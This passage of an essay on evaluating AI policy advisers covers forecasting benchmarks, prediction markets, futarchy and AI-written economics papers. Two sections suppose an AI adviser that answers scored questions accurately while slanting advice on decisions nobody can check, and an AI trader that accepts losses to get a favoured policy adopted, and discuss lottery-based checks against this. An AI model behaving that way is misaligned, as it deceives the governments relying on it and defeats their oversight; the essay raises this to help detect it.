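| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's basic models were barely better than a coin toss without the market price. Adding it improved them by more than 16 points, but copying the price unchanged would still have scored better. Dominus tested 527 entries, including old and simple ones, against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so they can fairly be tested alone. When tested that way, both probably added information beyond the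 market price.

Superforecasters had the market price too, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right", so the supplied prices don't obviously bias the comparison between people and machines. But a high score achieved with those prices may not show how well the system would do without them. Most policy proposals have no market price, so a ministry should score its adviser on questions without one, or count only how much the adviser's forecasts improve on the price.

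Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes this to harder questions entering the pool, which moved the reference point for the whole index.

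### Newer contests between people and AI

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent evidence. It compares its ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions, and hides the Pros' answers so the bots cannot copy them.

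In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question, equivalent to giving 41% to an outcome that happened when the Pros gave it 50%. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a gap of 1.25 points, equivalent to 49.4% against 50%. With only 99 shared questions, the bots' true score could have been anywhere from almost five points behind the Pros' to more than two ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

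The ten best bots lost by 0.26 points as a team, whereas all 274 together lost by 12.08. A ministry that consults many AI systems should therefore choose the ones with the best records before averaging their forecasts.

Bots also enter the open Metaculus Cup, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he gives this result as a reason for changing his mind. He works with a company that makes one of the bots. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The contests do not settle whether the best AI or the best humans are slightly ahead, but either would be a far better forecaster than most governments have had. The AI also answers in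 minutes for a few dollars, so a ministry can afford to ask it hundreds of test questions.

### How long a record must be

Suppose a ministry wants an adviser that gives the right answer to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and would reject one that is right only 70% of the time. The number of questions it needs is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.8. The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a 70% adviser to 5%, and the 0.84 again sets the power at 80%. The answer is 119 questions. The adviser passes if it gets at least 92 of them right.

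| What the ministry wants to tell apart | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| An 80% adviser from a fixed standard of 70% | 119 |
| An 80% adviser from a fixed standard of 75% | about 440 |
| An 80% adviser from a 70% standard, when questions come in related groups of ten | about 330 |
| An 80% adviser from a 70% adviser who makes unrelated mistakes | about 230 |
| An 80% adviser from a 70% adviser who makes mostly the same mistakes | about 85 |

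The third row assumes a correlation of 0.2 within each group, which ten questions about regional employment in a possible recession might have. It uses the same correction as for people at one job centre.

In the last two rows, both advisers answer the same questions, and only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to rank them. In the final row, only the better adviser is right on 12% of questions, and only the worse one is right on 2%. Because their results match on the rest, chance is less likely to reverse their order. Two models with similar training may therefore be easy to rank, even though neither is much use as a check on the other.

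A ministry that evaluated six of its own labour-market policies a year would need 20 years to collect 119 results. It would have to use results from elsewhere, as Vivalt did, and avoid treating related results as independent. Her 862 questions for GPT-6 Astra came from 21 papers, and results from the same paper tend to rise and fall together, so the questions amount to far fewer than 862 independent tests.

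A record also goes out of date, because by the time an AI system has built up a long one, its developer has probably replaced it. The ministry can test the new model on old questions, but only those whose answers appeared after it was trained, which is why Astra's sample was so much smaller than the full 1,459. A partial solution is to keep using the old model until the new one has done as well on enough new questions.

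### From questions with answers to questions without

Even a long record covers only questions that have been settled. Of the 39 papers that passed Vivalt's first screening, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two studied bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid. These papers provide a good deal of evidence about letters, prices and training programmes, but very little about monetary regimes or border closures, which nobody can randomise. The adviser's record includes the fewest results on the policies for which a government has the least other evidence.

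Test questions also tend to be settled sooner than policy forecasts. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all had answers within about five months, while a forecast about wage insurance takes at least a year to check and one about lifetime earnings takes decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, a second system at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5% to 10%. The close agreement is reassuring, but all three may have started from the same history of failed vaccines, and nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

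An accurate near-term record may also fail to show whom to believe about the long term. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well. The short-term results give no reason to prefer either group's view of the next century, and 38 questions would be too few to detect even a fairly large difference in skill.

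Good forecasters can also fail when conditions are new. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, as part of the 17.4-million-line Lean proof of its generalised form that Aaronson wrote about. This miss alone would be weak evidence of a flaw in the forecasts, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. The AI adviser's re-employment forecast may have a similar problem, because it depends on a labour market that AI is changing quickly.

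Policy questions are also conditional, because they ask what will happen if the government does something. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A new test was a few months away.

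A correct conditional forecast can still mislead about causes. Governments may introduce wage insurance when layoffs are rising, for example. Re-employment would then be lower in countries that adopted the scheme, even if the scheme helped, and an adviser could predict this accurately without knowing what the scheme does. To study the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes, which no country can do. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to an economy.

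Vivalt's results are more encouraging on this point, since the models answered questions about treatment effects fairly well, and these are all causal questions. A study plan may make such questions easier by describing both the treated group and the comparison group. A ministry could likewise describe what would happen to jobseekers with and without the scheme.

Nobody can score the adviser on questions that can't be checked, so the ministry should measure how quickly its accuracy falls as questions get harder to check. It could separately score forecasts for one month, one year and two years ahead, and forecasts about familiar and unfamiliar policies. If accuracy is 85% at one month and 70% at two years, the ministry has no reason to expect 85% for a question about the next decade. If accuracy barely falls, it is more reasonable to trust the adviser slightly beyond the tested range, though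 a forecast for 2060 would still be far outside it.

### Advisers with a reason to behave differently

All this assumes that the adviser tries equally hard to be right on every question. Suppose its developer owns data centres, and the ministry asks for advice on taxing them. The adviser could honestly forecast employment, inflation and the results of a hundred trials, then overstate the harm the tax would do. Its excellent record would come from real knowledge, unlike that of the charlatan in the theorems on testing experts, who knows nothing and passes by a trick.

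The slant could also come from the AI system itself. If a system had acquired aims of its own, it would have the same reason to be accurate on questions that people score and to slant its advice only on decisions they cannot check. The forecasting tests above did not test for this behaviour, and a good score in them is no evidence against it.

A ministry can make this harder by hiding which answers it will check. It could collect forecasts for 100 possible policies and then choose 20 by lot for trials. If the adviser had slanted ten of the 100, the chance that at least one of them ended up in a trial would be about 90%. The slant would still be hard to notice, because ordinary errors are large enough that many honest forecasts would also be three points too high. The ministry would have to look for errors that consistently favour the same interest.

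The lottery works only for policies that a trial could test. Nobody will ever run a controlled test of a new constitution, and an AI system can presumably recognise that. For advice of that sort, a ministry has to examine the argument and who would gain from the policy.

### Forecasting an effect and choosing a policy

Even with a good forecast of what wage insurance would do, the ministry has to compare the scheme with other uses of the money before adopting it, and small errors matter more in a comparison. Suppose one policy would raise re-employment by three percentage points and another by five. If the adviser's errors are normally distributed, have the median size that Vivalt found and are independent for the two policies, it will rank the better one first only about 64% of the time. It would do better if the errors were shared, for instance because it was too optimistic about the whole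 labour market, since shared errors cancel in a comparison.

Costs can also reverse the ranking of two policies. If a million people lose their jobs each year, a $1.2 billion scheme that raises re-employment by three percentage points puts 30,000 more of them back in work, at $40,000 each. Reminder letters that raise re-employment by one point for $10 million would cost $1,000 per extra person in work. If the adviser ranked policies by the size of their effects, it could forecast both effects perfectly and still recommend the wrong policy.

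The right choice may depend on whether the ministry wants a policy to adopt or one to test. A policy with an uncertain effect can be a poor choice for the whole country but an excellent one for a trial, because the ministry can drop it if it fails. Vivalt ranked the questions by the most likely size of the effect and then by a high but plausible size, the 90th percentile of each forecast. Between 21% and 40% of the top tenth changed, depending on the model. Her rankings left out costs and treated all outcomes as equally valuable, which a government cannot do.

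A good record on these tests may not extend to policies that the adviser invents, because the tests used trials that human researchers thought worth running. An AI system that searched 10,000 possible benefit rules for the one with the highest forecast would tend to pick a rule whose effect it had overestimated, since an overestimate moves a rule up the ranking. Its forecasts could be accurate on average across ordinary policies and still be much too high for the one it recommends. The ministry should therefore keep a separate record for policies that the adviser proposed itself.

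Some existing trials compare many versions of a policy at once, such as ten ways of helping jobseekers, and would allow a direct test of an adviser's choices. The ministry could give an AI system the ten descriptions, the cost of each and the government's goal, and ask which version to adopt. The score would be the chosen version's gain over the average, divided by the best version's gain over the average. If the average version raised re-employment by one percentage point, the best by five and the adviser's choice by four, the adviser would score three quarters. A good score would show that the adviser can choose well from a list, but not whether the list included the best possible policy.

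## Market evidence: betting on what a policy would do

A ministry could also find out whether anyone will bet against its AI adviser. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if at least 52% of jobless people are back in work within a year, and it trades at 40 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents per contract, so she buys and pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 30% sells and pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people usually read it as the probability of the event, here 40%.

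Traders don't have to explain their reasoning to the minister, who only has to read the price. A labour economist who doubts the forecast can sell the contract, even if she would do badly in a debate because she can't break her doubt into steps. She loses money if she is wrong, so she has a reason not to trade if she knows nothing.

That reading is approximate. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a simple model by the economist Charles Manski in which a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². In that model, a price of 40 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 16% to 64%. Under other assumptions the price equals the average belief, so the accuracy of prices has to be checked against outcomes.

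Contracts with different thresholds give probabilities for a range of outcomes. If "at least 52%" trades at 40 cents and "at least 54%" at 15 cents, the implied chance of a result between the two is 25%.

### Which findings would replicate

The closest thing to a test of markets on causal claims comes from researchers betting on whether published experiments would give the same result when repeated. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported results from such markets for a large psychology project. If a price above 50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 29 of 41 studies, or 71%.

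Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*. Eleven (61%) replicated, and effects averaged 66% of their original size. The market prices implied a replication rate of at least 67%, so traders were a little too optimistic.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which summarises the pooled results, reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and surveys of experts 66%. Only about half of results hold up in large replication projects, so both methods were useful. But a ministry could get most of the benefit by surveying 50 economists instead of running a market.

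*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a later project that used market prices to choose which studies to repeat. Researchers traded on 41 online experiments, knowing that the project would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. A government with 50 policy ideas and money for ten trials could use a market in the same way to help choose which ones to test.

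### Markets in economic statistics

*The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) reports that trading on prediction markets reached nearly $64 billion in 2025 and was on pace for $325 billion in 2026. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which American regulators oversee, and Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency.

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with the consensus of professional economists on the day each statistic came out.

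| Statistic | Economists' average error (percentage points) | Kalshi's average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 |

Kalshi's forecasts were never significantly worse than the economists', and for headline inflation they were significantly better on some measures. On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the most likely outcome on Kalshi matched the eventual rate decision. Futures markets did slightly worse because of a single meeting in September 2024.

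Prices can also show risks that an average forecast does not. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, found that Kalshi's probabilities of high inflation helped predict it even when the market's average forecast stayed close to the economists' consensus.

Market prices are less reliable for unlikely events. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought contracts costing under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, because the events happened even less often than the prices implied. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports a loss of 19.3 cents per dollar on such purchases on Polymarket, but a gain of 4.1 cents when contracts are grouped by event, so the size of the bias is uncertain. A ministry should still be wary of reading a 5-cent price as a 5% risk of disaster.

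These markets are good evidence that traders can predict a number due out within weeks, on subjects that many professionals already forecast. They are much weaker evidence that traders can predict what a policy would do. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, but the largest were about what the government would do, such as whether it would shut down or whether it would ban TikTok. A market on whether parliament will pass wage insurance doesn't predict whether the scheme would work.

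### Governing by conditional markets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed markets that address the effect of a decision. They are conditional markets, in which the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money unless the government adopts a named policy. He calls government by such markets futarchy. Elected politicians would decide what to aim for, and traders would bet on how to get there. For wage insurance, it would work like this:

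1. Parliament chooses a measure of success, here the share of jobless people back in work within a year.
2. An exchange opens two markets. In both, a contract pays one cent for each percentage point of that share, so 53% would pay 53 cents. Trades in one market count only if the government adopts wage insurance, and trades in the other count only if it does not.
3. People trade until a fixed date. Suppose the prices end at 53 cents with the scheme and 50 cents without it.
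4. The government adopts the scheme, because the price with it is higher.
5. The exchange cancels every trade in the "without" market. A year later, the contracts in the other market pay out.

An exchange can also build a conditional price from ordinary contracts. If a contract on "the government adopts the scheme and at least 52% find work" costs 24 cents, and one on "the government adopts the scheme" costs 60 cents, the implied chance of reaching 52% with the scheme is 24/60, or 40%. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows the method with the example of moving troops to prevent a war.

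Parliament's choice of measure matters a great deal because the prices above don't reflect the $1.2 billion a year that wage insurance costs or the pay cuts that many people take. Parliament could require a gap of at least two percentage points before adopting the scheme, or choose a measure that includes wages and cost. Either way, politicians have to make the value judgement openly, before trading starts.

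### Twelve points from a policy that does nothing

The main objection is that the gap between the two prices may not be the effect of the policy. Suppose wage insurance has no effect on re-employment, which will be 60% if the economy is strong and 40% if it is weak. Strong and weak economies are equally likely. Ministers know more about the economy than traders do, and they will adopt the scheme 80% of the time if the economy is strong, because there is money to spare, and 20% of the time if it is weak.

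Traders know all this except the state of the economy. If the government adopts the scheme, they can infer that the economy is probably strong, so honest prices are

with the scheme: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 cents

without the scheme: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 cents.

The gap makes the scheme appear to raise re-employment by 12 percentage points when its real effect is zero, even though nobody has made a mistake or tried to cheat. A trader who is certain that the scheme is useless still can't profit from the gap, because 56 and 44 correctly predict what will happen in each case.

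The error can also make a good policy look harmful. If ministers mostly adopt the scheme when the economy is weak, the prices are reversed. Even if the scheme had a real benefit of three points, the market price would be 47 cents with it and 56 without it, and the government would reject a policy that works.

The problem disappears if traders know as much as ministers. In a strong economy both prices would be 60 cents, and in a weak one both would be 40. The size of the false effect depends on how much traders would learn from the decision.

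### Dynomight and Hanson

Hanson has discussed a version of this objection since 1999, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, explained it using a presidential election. The objection attracted much more attention in June 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the government promises to do whatever the prices indicate.

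Dynomight's example uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and the exchange cancels the other market.

Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B if she expects other traders to find out which side it always lands on. If coin B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the flip will go ahead and she will win. If it always lands tails, they will bid the price down, the flip will be cancelled and she will get her money back. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, tried this with a real market in which the organiser would reveal coin B's type a day before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing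 debate* reports that coin B rose to about 90%.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets when the price is too low. Two traders could agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They would expect the same payout from any contract, so no contract could lead them to bid differently.

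Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that the coin prices were badly biased, but argued that this happens only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. In Bailey's market, the prices became accurate once everyone knew which coin B was. Hanson advises making the decision at that point, using the latest prices. If the right moment is uncertain, the market can offer "wait" as a third option each time.

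Both are right about the coins, and they mainly disagree about how easily a real decision can meet Hanson's condition. A company board that votes at a fixed time could come close, but a cabinet usually learns things in private, bargains until the last minute and postpones the vote. For wage insurance, I expect ministers to see tax receipts and draft budgets that traders have not seen. The ministry should therefore treat a gap between the prices as weak evidence of an effect, much like a comparison between countries that chose the scheme and countries that did not.

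### Deciding by lot

Deciding by lottery makes the decision independent of what ministers know. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a government that rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to decide whether to adopt the policy. Traders bet on contracts that count only if the coin decides. In the example, the economy is then equally likely to be strong whichever way the coin falls, so both prices would be 50 cents and the false effect would disappear.

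Randomising also removes a reason to lie. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders can profit from misleading a market that simply picks the option with the best price. Suppose the market pays traders according to how much they improve the forecast's Brier score, and the last trader knows the true chance of reaching the re-employment target.

| | Current price | True chance | Gain from correcting the price |
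| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the scheme | 75% | 80% | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Without the scheme | 40% | 70% | 0.30² = 0.09 |

If she is honest, the government adopts the scheme and she earns 0.0025. If she corrects the "without" price but pushes the "with" price down to 60%, the government rejects the scheme and she earns 0.09, which is 36 times as much. The exchange then cancels her false trade, so it costs her nothing.

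Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market can remove this incentive if every option has some chance of being chosen and its payouts are divided by that chance. Suppose the government follows the prices 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. Payouts on the unlikely option are then 20 times as large. The trader expects 0.0925 if she is honest and 0.0525 if she lies as before.

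The drawback is that the government must sometimes adopt a policy that traders expect to do worse. A 5% chance of adopting a rejected $1.2 billion scheme costs $60 million a year on average. Lowering the chance to 1% reduces that to $12 million, but payouts on the unlikely option are then 100 times as large, and few traders could cover the possible losses. No government would decide on a new constitution or a border closure by lottery against its best judgement, and traders would not believe a government that promised to do so.

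Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the policies it would otherwise have adopted. A reader objected that the market would need a separate price for random rejections, and the wage-insurance example supports the objection. The ordinary "without" price would rise only from 44 to 44.6 cents, because most rejections would still be deliberate. But a contract that counted only after a random rejection would trade at 56 cents, the same as the "with" price, and correctly show no effect. Hanson's version still gives no reliable estimate for policies the government was going to reject.

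If the government can randomise which job centres adopt the policy, instead of whether the whole country does, it can run an ordinary trial. Traders could then bet on the trial's result, and the market would help mainly by giving an early estimate or showing which trials are worth running.

### Too few traders

Conditional markets on dull policies may attract hardly any traders. Even on Kalshi, the median contract that Bürgi and colleagues studied had $8,982 in total trading. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged about $8,000 in trading, and Asterisk reports that one of them gave German cases a 3% chance of reaching a level they reached a week later. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the exchanges it studied beat poll-based models in the 2024 presidential race, but thinly traded markets on individual House districts were less accurate.

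Asterisk found that higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Having informed traders may matter more than having many traders. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which about 3% of traders accounted for most of the price movement towards the right answer.

A government can attract informed traders by paying for a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, found that a subsidised one eased the shortage of trading in a laboratory market. Hanson devised a widely used pricing formula for such programs. For a contract and its opposite, it sets the price at

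p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of each that traders have bought, and b controls how slowly the price moves. The government can lose at most b × ln 2, so a maximum loss of $1 million allows a b of about 1.44 million.

Suppose the "with" price is 50 cents and a trader knows that 53 is right. She can expect to earn only about $2,600 by correcting it, too little to pay for much research. The government could raise the reward without risking more money by narrowing the contract's range. If the contract pays nothing at 45% re-employment, $1 at 60% and a proportional amount in between, the same correction earns about $120,000. Both figures assume that the market goes ahead. A 50% chance that the exchange cancels it would halve them.

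Long waits reduce the reward further. A contract bought at 50 cents and worth 53 cents returns 6% after a year, but if the exchange cancels the market half the time, the average return is only 3%, less than a savings account paying 4%. At that 4% interest rate, even a guaranteed payment of $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today, so prices on distant outcomes will be too low unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds.

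### Traders who care about the decision

Companies that would gain from a $1.2 billion scheme might spend a few million dollars to influence the market. Hanson argues that this should attract informed traders, who profit by correcting the price. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had an incentive to push prices up, but prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for that incentive.

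Results outside the laboratory are less reassuring. In a field experiment on Manifold, researchers randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. Other traders reversed part of the change, but some of it was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, so manipulation is a greater concern for a market on wage insurance that hardly anyone uses.

Conditional markets also make some manipulation cheap. A company that wants the scheme can sell "without" contracts to push their price down. If the government then adopts the scheme, the exchange cancels those trades, so the company pays for the manipulation only if the government rejects the scheme. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes similar attacks on markets that use the price of a digital token as the measure of success, and concludes that people still have to review the proposals.

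Hanson wants insiders to trade. Their information would bring prices closer to what ministers know and so reduce the false effect. But an official who can influence the decision could bet and then steer the decision to suit the bet. Ordinary insider trading is already a problem. In a case cited by the law firm Katten, American regulators charged a member of the armed forces in April 2026 over trades on contracts about Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A ministry could get much of the benefit without this risk by publishing its information before trading closes and banning decision-makers from trading.

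The wording of a bet can also cause problems. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes traders who predicted an event correctly but lost their bets on a technicality. "Back in work" would need a precise definition covering part-time jobs, self-employment and people who find work and lose it again. Once money depends on that definition, the statisticians who apply it would need protection from pressure.

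### When the traders are AI systems

AI systems could solve the shortage of traders. A reward of $2,600 is too small for a team of economists but ample for a system that can study the question for a few dollars. One company put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, and the person who runs it reports in Asterisk that even those early models outperformed most human traders. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. A rival system with a good reason to doubt the adviser's forecast could make money by betting against it, without having to persuade a judge.

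But copies of one model are not independent traders, just as they are not independent advisers. If 1,000 accounts all run the same model, the price is mostly that model's forecast, even if trading is heavy. The exchange could require each account to disclose which model it uses and cap the total that accounts using the same model can bet.

The adviser's own trades create a further problem. Asking its developer to bet on the advice has some merit, since a developer that won't pay 51 cents for a contract its system values at 53 may not believe the forecast. But the adviser would then profit from the decision it recommends, and it could use the trick that Othman and Sandholm identified. An AI system that wanted the policy adopted for reasons of its own might also accept trading losses to get its way, so the risk of losing money might not keep it honest.

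A ministry could run one market open to everyone and another that excluded its AI adviser and other systems built on the same model. If the prices differed, the ministry would know that the adviser was moving the open market, but not whether the adviser was wrong. The second market would need enough independent traders for its price to be informative.

### Conditional markets in practice

The longest-running real trial is MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain that has used conditional markets to make decisions since 2023. Each proposal opens two markets in the organisation's digital token. Trades in one count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's average price over several days is high enough in the "pass" market compared with the "fail" market. MetaDAO shows that an organisation can work this way, but not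 that its decisions are better than a board's would have been, because nobody made the same decisions by another method. A token also has a market price every minute, while a ministry would have to wait at least a year to learn how many people found work.

Manifold users tried a smaller version by playing rock-paper-scissors against one opponent, using conditional markets to choose each move. They won 4–3, which could easily be chance. Metaculus has published conditional forecasts for policies, but according to Asterisk, the people who might use them have not done so.

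The American government nearly tested a market of this kind in the early 2000s. The Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would have let people trade on political and military events in the Middle East, including the possible effects of American decisions. Robin D. Hanson was one of its principal architects from 2001 to 2003, according to his George Mason University profile. In July 2003, two senators attacked the project as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

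## Observed use: AI policy work in governments and research

Governments have hardly used conditional markets, but AI policy work is already common. Some AI systems write whole policy papers unattended, and governments use AI to search for evidence and draft rules. Several official reports have cited sources that do not exist. Hardly any of this work was set up as an experiment, so there are usually no correct answers to check it against and no comparison group, but there is a record of which mistakes people noticed and how they noticed them.

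### A paper that nobody edited

Furman's 90-page paper came from a system he calls Paperwright. Furman, in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, describes what happens after someone types in a topic:

1. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, picks a question and reads the literature.
2. It writes a plan for the analysis, and the system time-stamps the plan before there are any results.
3. It gathers the data, runs the analysis and writes the paper.
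4. Simulated referees review the paper blind.
5. The system checks every number, quotation and citation against its source, and holds back a paper if it can't trace a number.

The time-stamped plan guards against mistaking a chance result for a real effect. An analyst who runs 20 tests of a policy that does nothing has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result, and could report only that one. With a plan on file, readers can see which test came first. One Paperwright paper, on who buys US government debt, reports in full that its planned test failed because the Treasury signals its borrowing so clearly that there were no surprises to measure. But the time stamp covers only a single run, so someone could order 20 papers with slightly different prompts and publish the one they liked. Outsiders could not tell, because Paperwright is private.

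For a paper from October 2026 on whether data centres raise electricity prices, Claude used air-pollution permits to date the first data centre in each of 182 American counties. It compared prices there with prices in counties that did not have one yet, and found no detectable change in household prices over six years. The estimate was a fall of 0.4%, but a more cautious calculation could not rule out changes between about −5% and +4.5%. A 4.5% rise would add nearly $7 to a $150 monthly bill.

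Human researchers also disagree about this question. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, found that data centres modestly lowered average electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that rates rose by about 3.6% for households and 6.6% for industry in counties that share a utility with few others. The household figure falls within Claude's wider range, so it is consistent with Claude's finding of "no detectable change". The industrial figure is harder to reconcile, because Claude found that industrial prices fell where the data centre was large. Tracing numbers can't settle that disagreement, because all the numbers in both papers could be correct for their own samples of counties.

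In his prompt for this paper, about 200 words long, Furman named the price data, suggested using permits for backup diesel generators to date the openings, and listed the statistical methods to use. So an expert had already made many of the choices a reviewer would want to examine. A minister without a labour economist could not write such a prompt for wage insurance and would have to leave those choices to the system.

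Furman told Irwin that fact-checked AI output is completely reliable, but he warns that these papers "are not verified", that nobody edited or reviewed them, and that they may contain mistakes. The papers also do not represent his views.

### A thousand papers from Zurich

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich does something similar on a much larger scale. Its Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) has produced about 1,000 papers that estimate the effects of real policies from public data. According to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's method, Claude does the research, and 11 models from seven companies help rank ideas and review the work. Separate reviews cover the research design, theory, tables and charts, and prose. Simulated referees then write reports, and Claude revises the paper. Other checks scan the code for fabricated data and test whether the results can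 be reproduced.

Papers that pass enter a tournament against human-written ones, which *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes as recent articles from the *American Economic Review* and a sister journal on economic policy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares two papers at a time and picks the better one. The lab chose a judge from a different company because a model may favour its own writing, and it swaps the order of the papers in case order affects the choice.

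Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, compared 981 of the AI papers with 41 human ones. The human papers had an average Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) of 1743, against 1263 for the AI papers. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that an average human paper beats an average AI paper is

1 / (1 + 10^(−480/400)) = 94%.

Zampa mainly asked whether AI papers do better on heavily studied subjects. He turned each paper's abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, did the same for 1.67 million economics abstracts, and measured how close each paper's 100 nearest neighbours were. The closer the neighbours, the more crowded the paper's area. Among AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in crowding went with 45 more Elo points, enough to turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning. Among human papers, it went with 11 more points, which could easily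 be due to chance.

This fits the idea that AI systems do better work where they have more examples to learn from, but the evidence is weak. With 41 human papers, the plausible range for the human figure is −34 to +56, which includes the AI figure of 45. The judge is also an AI model and might score papers on familiar subjects higher. Zampa thinks this bias is less likely because the human papers show no clear pattern, but he calls his interpretation suggestive. If he is right, a ministry should expect better AI work on ordinary unemployment benefits, which economists have studied for decades, than on wage insurance, which few countries have tried.

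A paper can win a tournament and still be wrong. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* about an AI verifier that two of the Zurich researchers ran on 1,000 APE papers. The verifier flagged errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, in some cases one that invalidated the main result. Most of those papers had presumably passed APE's own AI reviewers first. Either the reviewers missed many errors or the verifier raises many false alarms, and both would be a problem for a ministry that relies on such checks.

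*The Economist* also had the company Refine check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, using several AI models and a human reviewer. One in ten had a grave error. The two exercises used different procedures, so 84% and 10% are not comparable, although the difference in procedures probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### AI referees and human ones

The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to review economics and social-science papers publicly, offers a closer comparison. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro, with the same instructions the experts had. They compared the reviewers' rankings of the papers using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

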